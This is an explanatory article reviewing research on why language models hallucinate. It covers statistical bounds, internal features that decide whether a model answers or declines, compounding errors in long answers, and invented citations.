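Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although some researchers and journalists have concluded that it is. Their counterexample is a program that answers only the questions its database of answers and calculator cover, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. A model that always replies "I don't know" also never invents anything.

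Their bound allows for this by accounting for miscalibration. The training text contains actual birthdays for Lindqvist's contemporaries, so a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" has a miscalibration of 1, which reduces the bound to zero. The bound implies errors only for calibrated models, which pre-training tends to produce. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Post-training can teach them to abstain, although common scoring rules reward guessing.

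The memory bounds also allow a model to avoid invention by abstaining, since they apply only to a model that accepts at least some true claims. Guo and Li conclude that when the supply of plausible claims is unlimited, a model can avoid accepting any false ones only by rejecting everything or by having unlimited memory. In practice, a finite set of facts may fit in a model's weights, and a search function or database adds memory outside them. So a system can avoid invention, but if it relies on its weights alone and they can't hold all the facts, it has to give up some correct answers.

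*Innovation* (2026) separates whether a calibrated model must invent from how often it must do so. It analyses an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala, which led to the result for once-seen facts. In one version of that bound, the error term grows with the size of the training corpus, so once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen claims, the bound no longer rules out an invention rate of zero. Removing this dependence on corpus size requires another assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

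### Real facts are not random

Kalai and Vempala's bound assumes that every claim missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry, where known compounds make some new ones far more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show that under the original assumptions a model could hardly ever state a true claim it hadn't been trained on. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen claims that the training data make plausible but don't prove or disprove.

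If each claim on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model that writes such claims should produce one discovery for every invention. At 10%, it should produce one discovery for every nine inventions. The more facts a model has seen only once, the more are likely to remain unseen, so this theory predicts more discoveries as well as more inventions.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas that have given properties and DNA sequence changes that have given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries in both model families they tried. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated, as the theory predicts.

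Missing knowledge also can't explain every false answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two similar scientists, given a description that fits both and one fact that rules one of them out. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein but add that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The theory behind the test predicts that a model may still answer "Einstein" because training text connects him so strongly with relativity. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups with models from four companies, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many cases the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact on its own.

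The statistical theories also don't predict which claim a model will invent. They treat all false dates as interchangeable, so they can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 June rather than 16 June. A user who knows that 20% of the birthdays a model gives are invented still can't tell which ones to check.

### The link between invention and memorisation

The model with no information about Lindqvist's birthday had an average penalty of 5.9 nats on the date. General knowledge of English can't reduce that penalty. The model has to store the date, and storing one of 365 equally likely dates takes 5.9 nats of information. It also has to store the unpredictable words in a passage to predict them better, so pre-training rewards memorising both facts and passages. When Merullo and colleagues edited a model's weights to stop it reciting training text, the model also got worse at answering factual questions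 from memory.

Repeating a passage in training helps a model store it and can also reduce invention. Miao and Kearns repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those facts and left less probability for unseen combinations. Invention fell by up to 40%, with no loss of accuracy. In fine-tuned transformers, the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups they tried.

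For this reason, Miao and Kearns question the routine removal of duplicates from training data. Removing duplicates greatly reduces word-for-word copying, but it may leave more facts that appear only once. Developers might partly avoid this trade-off by repeating a fact in different sentences, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's varied biographies, so that the model learns the fact but no single wording dominates.

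## How a model comes to answer, guess or decline

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer instead of inventing one, but models with similar knowledge differ widely in how often they decline. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the subject of a question correctly 38.8% of the time. Llama invented a description for 30.0% of the questions and declined the other 31%, while Gemma invented one for 58.7% and declined less than 3%. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions.

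Something other than the amount of stored knowledge therefore affects whether a model attempts an answer. Researchers have found signals inside the network that track whether the model recognises a name, and they can make it guess or decline by changing those signals. It is harder to show that the model relies on the same signals when nobody changes them.

### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the names in between. They examined the model's internal numbers at the last token of each name, where a model tends to gather what it has stored about the name.

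Those numbers are hard to interpret directly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is called a feature, and it is active when it has a value above zero. They scored every feature by how well it separated the two groups:

separation score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

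To find features that detect unknown names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They then looked for features that worked for all four kinds of name, and the best ones were in the middle layers. One feature was active on films and songs the model knew, such as *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelt name "Michael Joordan".

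To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's pattern to the model's internal numbers:

new numbers = old numbers + α × pattern

They found the features in the completion model but steered the chat version. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often and invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

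Since the features came from the completion model, post-training could probably connect declining to a familiarity signal that pre-training had already produced.

The unknown-name feature also interferes with looking up stored facts. The attention heads that pick out details about a name attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the feature made them attend less to known names too. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to decline and, if it answers anyway, less likely to use any facts it has stored about the name.

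### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduces research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model, comes to answer, guess or decline. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked it in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, it said it couldn't find a record of him.

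The researchers traced which features contributed to the first word of each reply. A group of "can't answer" features was active for chat questions in general, so the assistant seems to decline by default. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while familiar names activate "known answer" features that suppress them. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and its "can't answer" features were weak or inactive.

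The researchers then changed the features and watched what happened to the replies.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Not enough to make the model decline |
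| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" | Eventually declines |

Without any interference, the model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Its "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the question was about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined to answer.

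The model apparently recognised Karpathy's name without having a reliable link to any of his papers. Recognising the name weakened its default to decline, so it made a plausible guess and named a famous paper in his field. A model can therefore answer because a person is familiar, even when it hasn't stored the particular fact requested.

Anthropic's researchers had to change the features by much more than they normally vary to get these effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

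### Does the model normally use these features?

Strong enough steering can change a model's behaviour through routes that the model never uses on its own. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked for this using the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found. Strong steering worked again, and Gemma 2 2B declined 79% of 400 questions about unknown names, up from 33%.

They then set the unknown-name feature to a high value within its normal range. The share of questions the model declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Setting the feature beyond its normal range at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

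In another test, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown names, then gave each question the value a signal normally takes in the other. Gemma declined 28 percentage points more often when the name was unknown, and Llama 3.1 8B 45 points more often. The table shows how much of that difference the swap accounted for. The last two rows replace the single feature with a broader signal, the average difference between the model's internal numbers for known and unknown names.

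| Signal | Share of the difference reproduced by adding the "unknown" value to a known name | Share removed by giving an unknown name the "known" value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-name feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, known-name feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, average difference | 27% | 61% |
| Llama, average difference | 89% | 7% |

None of the effects in the first two rows was clearly different from zero. The average difference had a much larger effect, but in opposite ways in the two models. In Llama, adding it was nearly enough to make the model decline, while removing it had little effect. Other parts of the network may carry the same information or compensate for its removal.

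Familiarity can also affect accuracy through something other than the known-name feature. The model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying all the internal numbers from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of the difference, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none.

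The effect of steering still depends on the direction of the push. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), pushing unknown and made-up names towards "familiar" cut the share of questions a model declined from 73% to zero. Random pushes of the same size, tested in Polish, never made the model decline and garbled its text instead.

A signal that identifies made-up names doesn't necessarily help the model decline. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal numbers that perfectly separated made-up places from real ones. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model gave about 99% of the probability to "Nor", the start of the name it had just read. Removing the direction made almost no difference to that prediction. The direction also lowered the scores of tokens that would begin a refusal, which made an invented answer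 more likely.

A model can also decline because a question is ambiguous or harmful. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared these two reasons with missing knowledge in Qwen3-4B. For missing knowledge, they used 64 pairs of questions, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. They subtracted the model's average internal numbers for the questions about real items from those for the questions about invented ones, and did the equivalent for the other two reasons.

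Steering the middle layers with any one of the three directions also changed how often the model declined for the other two reasons, so the three kinds of refusal seem to share some mechanisms. Che and Li's caution about steering experiments applies here too.

### An answer against "I don't know"

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, started from the model's output and worked backwards. They identified 17 tokens that usually begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know". They treated every other token as the possible start of an answer, and defined a margin just before the model writes its first token:

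margin = highest raw score of an answering token − highest raw score of a declining token

A positive margin means that the best answering token is more probable than the best declining token. At temperature 1, a margin of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as probable. Under greedy decoding, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline in 97.6% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this margin in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Some of the questions in each had an answer, and others didn't:

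- **KUQ** includes questions about unsolved problems and future events.
- **SQuAD 2.0** includes questions that sound plausible but that the accompanying passage doesn't answer.
- **MuSiQue** needs facts from several documents, and sometimes one of those documents is missing.

The margin was usually lower for the unanswerable questions. A score called AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.81. The models still preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also preferred to decline about 29% of the answerable questions.

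Since the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP layers add up, the margin can be split into a sum:

margin = constant + contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …

A contribution is positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours declining. On unanswerable questions, the running total rose through the first 80% of the layers, whether the models correctly declined or wrongly answered. It then fell sharply when they declined. When they answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to make them decline. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early layers build up a preference for answering, which later layers often do not reverse.

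### Finding the components behind the margin

To find the components that matter most, Nguyen and colleagues gave 72 to 87 promising candidates in each model a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They kept the model's weights fixed and tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once while pushing every dial up and once while pushing every dial down. A component counted as favouring answers if its dial stayed up when pushed down, and as favouring refusals if its dial stayed down when pushed up.

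The resulting circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. In three of the models, starting with four times as many candidates added at most two components of either kind. On its own, the circuit gave the margin the correct sign for 88% of questions.

The names of the two groups are somewhat misleading because the dials respond to the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions. In an example from the paper, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as favouring refusals, even though it pushes towards an answer on both. A component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones counts as favouring answers, even though it helps the model decline.

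This probably explains why switching off the components that supposedly favour answers made the models answer more. The models switched from declining to answering on about 32% of all questions, and from answering to declining on only 3%. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, with AUROC falling by 0.17 on average. These components must therefore contain much of the information a model needs to decline at the right time. The running totals are thus better evidence for the early and late pattern than counts of each kind of component by layer.

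Strengthening the two groups gave results closer to their names. The table shows averages for the ten models on held-out questions.

| Strength of the group | Answerable questions declined, after strengthening the components that favour answers | Unanswerable questions answered, after strengthening the components that favour refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| 3 times normal | 21.0% | 19.7% |
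| 1,000 times normal | 0.8% | 26.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues take the last row as a sign that the components favouring refusal are too weak to guarantee it. But multiplying a component's output by 1,000 overwhelms almost everything else in the network, so that row is weak evidence about an ordinary run. At three times normal strength, which is a more informative test, the two groups had similar effects.

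They also trained a small classifier to decide whether to answer from the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It was right about 81% of the time and wrongly declined 13% of answerable questions, compared with 69% and 32% for the sign of the margin. It also beat the margin on two benchmarks it wasn't trained on. The network therefore contains useful information about whether a question is answerable, and adding the contributions into a single number loses some of it.

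### Answering the unanswerable isn't always inventing

The 27% figure is not a rate of invention. One of the paper's two case studies uses a KUQ question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes. The benchmark treats this as an open research question, so the answer counts as a failure to decline, but many people would consider it a reasonable opinion.

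The model's margin on that question was +7.94, and a single MLP layer contributed +8.27. Without that contribution, and with everything else unchanged, the margin would have been slightly negative and the model would have declined.

In the other case, a passage about a Scottish election says that many of Labour's key figures were not returned to parliament, and the question asks whose key figures were returned. Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. This reply corrects the question's false premise and invents nothing, but it still counts as an error because the model was supposed to decline.

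The circuit's contributions to that reply added up to −5.22, but the full margin was about +1.4. Everything outside the circuit must have added about 6.6 in favour of answering, so the circuit doesn't always determine the outcome.

### Inventions that look like recall

All these accounts assume that a model's internal state differs when it lacks an answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this is true for only some invented answers. In their view, internal signals mostly show whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, not whether the result is true.

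A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often appear together in training text. Cheang and colleagues call an error based on this kind of misleading association an associated invention. If the model says that an obscure woman named Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may have no association with her name, in which case the answer is an unassociated invention.

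Researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each complete 12,293 factual sentences under greedy decoding. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the invention as associated, and otherwise as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated inventions and 7,381 unassociated ones.

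The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. It is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it too, and a wrong answer below it may still depend partly on the name. The two groups are better seen as depending on the name to different degrees than as two separate kinds of error.

Associated inventions looked much like correct answers inside the network. In both cases, the internal numbers for the name were about equally strong, a similar amount of information flowed from the name to the answer, and the model concentrated its probability on a few options. Some of this similarity arises because the researchers used attention to the name to sort the answers. But altering the numbers at the name or at the last token also affected both kinds of answer in similar ways, and neither alteration was used in the sorting.

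Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals could tell inventions from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC scores for Llama.

| Signal | Associated inventions | Unassociated inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal numbers at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Internal numbers at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
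| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row, page views, is measured outside the model. Page views alone detect unassociated inventions almost as well as the internal signals do, so a detector that seems to recognise false statements may largely be recognising obscure names. For associated inventions, page views and the answer's probability do no better than guessing. The internal signals do a little better, so they may contain slight information about the error.

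Fame also changes which kind of error is likely. For the least-viewed names, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated inventions and 94% were unassociated inventions. For the most-viewed names, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated inventions made up about 1% of the errors for obscure names and 29% for famous ones. If people mostly ask chatbots about well-known subjects, a larger share of the inventions they encounter will be associated ones, which are hard to detect. Associated inventions are also harder to train away. Llama learned to decline only 33% of new associated cases, compared with 82% of unassociated ones when it trained on those.

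### Where the accounts fit together

The findings about recognition and association are compatible, because a familiar name can both weaken the default to decline and bring up strong associations that lead to a wrong answer. Claude's answer about Karpathy looks like an associated invention, although nobody has applied the attention test to it. The table shows what the two accounts together would predict.

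| Example | Does the model recognise the name? | Would internal signals reveal an error? |
|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan plays basketball" | Yes | There is no error |
| "Michael Batkin plays pickleball" | No | Usually |
| "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" | Yes | Rarely |

Nguyen and colleagues' account implies that the network often has evidence against answering but gives it too little weight. This is harder to reconcile with Cheang and colleagues' account, because the network may have very little such evidence when it produces an associated invention.

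The two studies could both be right because they concern different errors. Nguyen and colleagues studied questions without an answer and explicitly left out wrong answers to ordinary questions, while Cheang and colleagues studied only ordinary factual questions. A model can compare a question with a document and find that something is missing. But when it gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago, nothing is missing from the prompt, and the wrong city has a higher score than the right one.

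A direct test, which neither group ran, would measure the margin and its separate contributions when a chat model produces associated inventions. If these measurements look the same as for correct answers, the problem is mainly that the network has no usable warning signal. If a classifier can use them to distinguish inventions from correct answers, the network has a warning signal but underuses it.

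### Longer answers, recitation and larger models

The margin describes only the first token of a reply. In the few cases where it failed to predict what the model did, the model had usually begun to answer and then changed course. In a long answer, a model could invent something at many points, often in the middle of a sentence. After "Marta Lindqvist was born on", a date naturally comes next, and none of the 17 declining tokens would fit. Even when a model is right to write a biography, it could still invent the birthday. Cheang and colleagues also used only short factual completions, so it is unclear whether either result applies to essays and other long text.

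Researchers also don't know how these components interact with the ones that start a recitation. Lasy and colleagues found their recitation circuits in a small completion model, whereas Nguyen and colleagues studied chat models. If someone asks a chatbot for the opening of a famous novel, recognising the title might make the model less likely to decline and also help it begin the quotation. Researchers could test this by changing the components that affect declining and measuring whether the model recites more or less, but none of these studies did so.

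Some evidence comes from larger models. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search for a circuit in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, and a classifier based on the circuit's components again improved decisions about when to answer. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they reply, but Itai and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-4B had nearly the same effects with reasoning on or off. Qwen3-4B is far smaller than the leading commercial models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is several generations old. A frontier model may also search the web before it answers, so its decision would depend on the pages it finds as well as on whether it recognises the name.

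## How true and false details mix in one answer

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Without searching the web, each gave a title and added a university and a year that nobody had asked for. Kalai finished the dissertation, *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001.

| Model | Title | University | Year |
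|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Wrong: "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Right: CMU | One year late: 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Wrong: "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Wrong: Harvard | Four years late: 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Wrong: "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | Wrong: MIT | Six years late: 2007 |

Only one of the nine details is right, but some of the wrong ones are close. All three titles belong to roughly the right field, and the title GPT-4o gave shares "online" and "machine learning" with the real one.

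Some details are also more specific than others. There are perhaps ten plausible years and a few dozen plausible universities, but the number of possible titles is practically unlimited. A guess therefore has a fair chance of getting the year right but almost no chance of getting the title right. If GPT-4o had said only that Kalai wrote a dissertation on machine learning at CMU in the early 2000s, its whole answer would have been true.

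### Common sentences, rare facts

GPT-4o's answer is a standard sentence with slots for a title, a university and a year. As with birthdays, a model learns the form of such a sentence much more easily than the facts. How it fills each slot depends on how often the training text mentions that fact about Kalai. His university probably appears in many biographies, while the title of his dissertation appears mainly in reference lists. The sentence reads just as smoothly when a detail is poorly supported.

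In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough guide to how often the training text mentions it. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

Among the 68, titles and first authors became more accurate even at fairly low citation counts. Coauthors and journals were nearly always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. This may be because people who discuss a paper usually mention its title and first author but rarely its other details.

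The year's accuracy showed no relationship to citations. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when research on the topic was most active. But the prompt asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023, which may have influenced the model. One table compares four faulty references with the real papers. GPT-4.1 dated all four 2023, but the papers came out between 2020 and 2022. The analysis also left out the 15 perfect references, which all had the right year.

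### Ten details at 95% each

Suppose a biography contains ten details, and the model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance that all ten are right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each detail in a biography has a 95% chance of being correct, about four in ten biographies with ten details each would contain an error. With 14 details, a biography is more likely than not to contain one. If accuracy rises to 99% per detail, it takes 69 details to reach that point. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) apply the same calculation to tasks with many steps, and point out that it assumes constant accuracy, independent steps and no corrections.

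Errors in a language model's answer are unlikely to be independent of one another. They cluster in answers about obscure subjects, which the model has learned less well. An early error also becomes part of the context, which makes later text more likely to agree with it.

Suppose accuracy stays at 95% until the first error and then falls to 80%. The chance of a perfect biography is still 60%, because the drop comes only after an error. But biographies with errors contain about 2.0 on average, up from 1.2.

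### When one error leads to another

One of Niimi's faulty references resembles a 2020 article in volume 63 of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023 and the volume as 66. The magazine publishes one volume a year, so 66 is the right volume for 2023. The requested format put the year before the volume, so the model probably generated a volume number to match the wrong year it had just written.

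Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime. Both models wrote "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time, then justified that answer. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and in a separate conversation GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

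When the researchers asked about the false supporting claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT rejected 67%, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors. But the correct reply to every check was "no", so a general tendency to say "no" could have inflated both figures. Asking the models to work step by step before answering prevented most of the wrong answers.

Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers. In each turn, they named a word and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier totals wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of earlier errors rose. The effect was no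 smaller in larger models, but it did not appear in models that write out their reasoning before answering.

Two other papers also suggest that earlier mistakes can lead to later ones. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models took a multiple-choice science test, and more than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models did much worse on a number puzzle after they were given a wrong draft solution, even when they had correctly judged the draft wrong.

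In biographies, by contrast, an early false claim seems to have little effect on the accuracy of later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write about 183 people, then changed facts in the first sentence and let the model continue. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The share of true claims fell from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, but rose from 90.8% to 91.2% across everything after the first sentence. In biographies they hadn't altered, a false claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be false, but the effect didn't last.

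Longer biographies were less accurate. About 94.5% of claims were true in 100-word biographies, compared with 90.5% in biographies of around 500 words. Zhao and colleagues think the model runs out of facts it can reproduce reliably. To test this, they compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

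These results are compatible if an error spreads mainly when later text has to agree with it. A factorisation has to agree with an earlier claim that a number isn't prime, but a list of Ford's films doesn't have to agree with a wrong birth date. The running-total experiment needs a different explanation, because its scoring allowed for wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. A single false sentence in a biography may not be enough to set such a pattern.

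### The first invented token

When Claude 3.5 Haiku made up the claim that Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays pickleball, it could have named many other sports. But once it had written "Pickle", the token "ball" was almost certain. A made-up detail can therefore start with an uncertain token and continue with nearly certain ones.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers to tasks such as summarising a document. Annotators had marked the parts of each answer that the source didn't support. For four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Snel and Oh recomputed the next-token distribution at every position and measured how spread out it was:

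entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 5.9 when 365 options are equally likely. It separated the first token of an invented passage from supported text with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5, which is chance level. The median invented passage was six to eight tokens long, so entropy was almost no help in detecting most of its tokens.

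Some of this difference isn't caused by invention, because the end of a true name is also easy to predict. Snel and Oh compared invented tokens with supported tokens in general, not with tokens at the same position in true names. Their result is useful for designing a detector, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in entropy is specific to false text.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a model's internal numbers to look for invented names, dates and citations. They collected long answers to thousands of prompts, including requests for biographies, references and accounts of court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and labelled each item as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia text, the labelling system found 81%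 of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

They used the labels to train a simple classifier that scores each token as the model writes it:

probability that the token is part of an invention = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of the model's internal numbers at that token, from a layer near the end of the network. The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. An item's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag it.

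On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also made small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90, while methods based on the model's uncertainty reached 0.71. That version caught 72% of the invented items when the threshold was set to flag 10% of the supported ones.

That would still produce many false alarms. If ten of the 100 items in an answer were invented, the detector would flag about seven of them, but it would also flag nine items that were not invented. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

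The method can also miss a false connection between real things. For example, DeepSeek's answer put a real person at a real university where he didn't write his dissertation. Such errors may be like the associated inventions that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect.

### Which parts of a reference are wrong

References are a good test of partly true text because anyone can check each part against a database. One of Niimi's examples is "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which GPT-4.1 presented as a 2010 marketing paper. The paper doesn't exist, but the journal given is real, two of the authors' names match those on another paper, and the start of the title comes from a different one. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes similar patterns, including titles that closely paraphrase those of real papers.

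For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55% gave a title that matched no known paper. Another 31% named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, including the only 15% of all responses that were correct in every field. The table shows how accurate the other details were in that 31%.

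| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| Journal | 97.1% |
| Year | 95.8% |
| Author list | 51.7% |
| All fields together | 48.3% |

Most of the faulty author lists had the right first author followed by invented coauthors. Topaz and colleagues counted a list as correct only if every name was right and in order. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of six names right, the whole list would be right only 53% of the time. The researchers accepted "et al.", so models could have reduced this risk by using it.

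The year was far more accurate than in Niimi's sample, partly because this group includes only papers that a model could identify. Even then, a model could get the authors wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time. Opus got the authors right for 79% of those papers, and Sonnet for 29%.

Newer models did better but still made many errors. Among the five models released in 2026, 35% of responses were invented and 32% were fully correct. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest invention rate of all the models at 10%, but it declined 52% of the requests and invented 21% of the references it gave.

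Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models for 108,000 computer science references in eight citation styles. Author names were also the least accurate field, and citation style changed each field's error rate by less than four percentage points. This fits the idea that a model learns the form of a reference separately from its content.

Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier for each field to detect errors from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-32B. The classifiers scored AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own fields but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. The model may therefore have a separate error signal for each field, although a classifier trained on names might also fail on years because the network represents numbers differently from names. In a second model, the signals overlapped more.

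Web search doesn't fully stop models from mixing true and false details. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 papers. With search on, the models filled in 83.6% of the reference fields correctly, and 50.9% of the references were fully correct. Each reference had an average of 8.3 checkable fields, so only about 23% would have been fully correct if the errors were independent. The errors were instead concentrated in some of the references.

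The errors were therefore clustered, partly because the sample mixed famous papers with obscure and very recent ones. But the clustering was just as clear among the recent papers alone. GPT-5 got 56.9% of the fields right in references to these papers. If errors were independent, about 1% of the references would have been fully correct, but 23% were. Some references had the wrong author, title and venue together, probably because the model had described a different paper. But about 60% of all errors were missing fields, so incomplete references may account for much of the clustering.

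### Scoring an answer that is partly true

Many researchers score a long answer by splitting it into small factual claims, checking each one and reporting the share that is supported. Zhao and colleagues automated this by checking each claim against a Wikipedia page, then searching Google for any that the page didn't support. Their method agreed with human judges on 89% of 786 claims, compared with 70% for an older method that used a single Wikipedia page.

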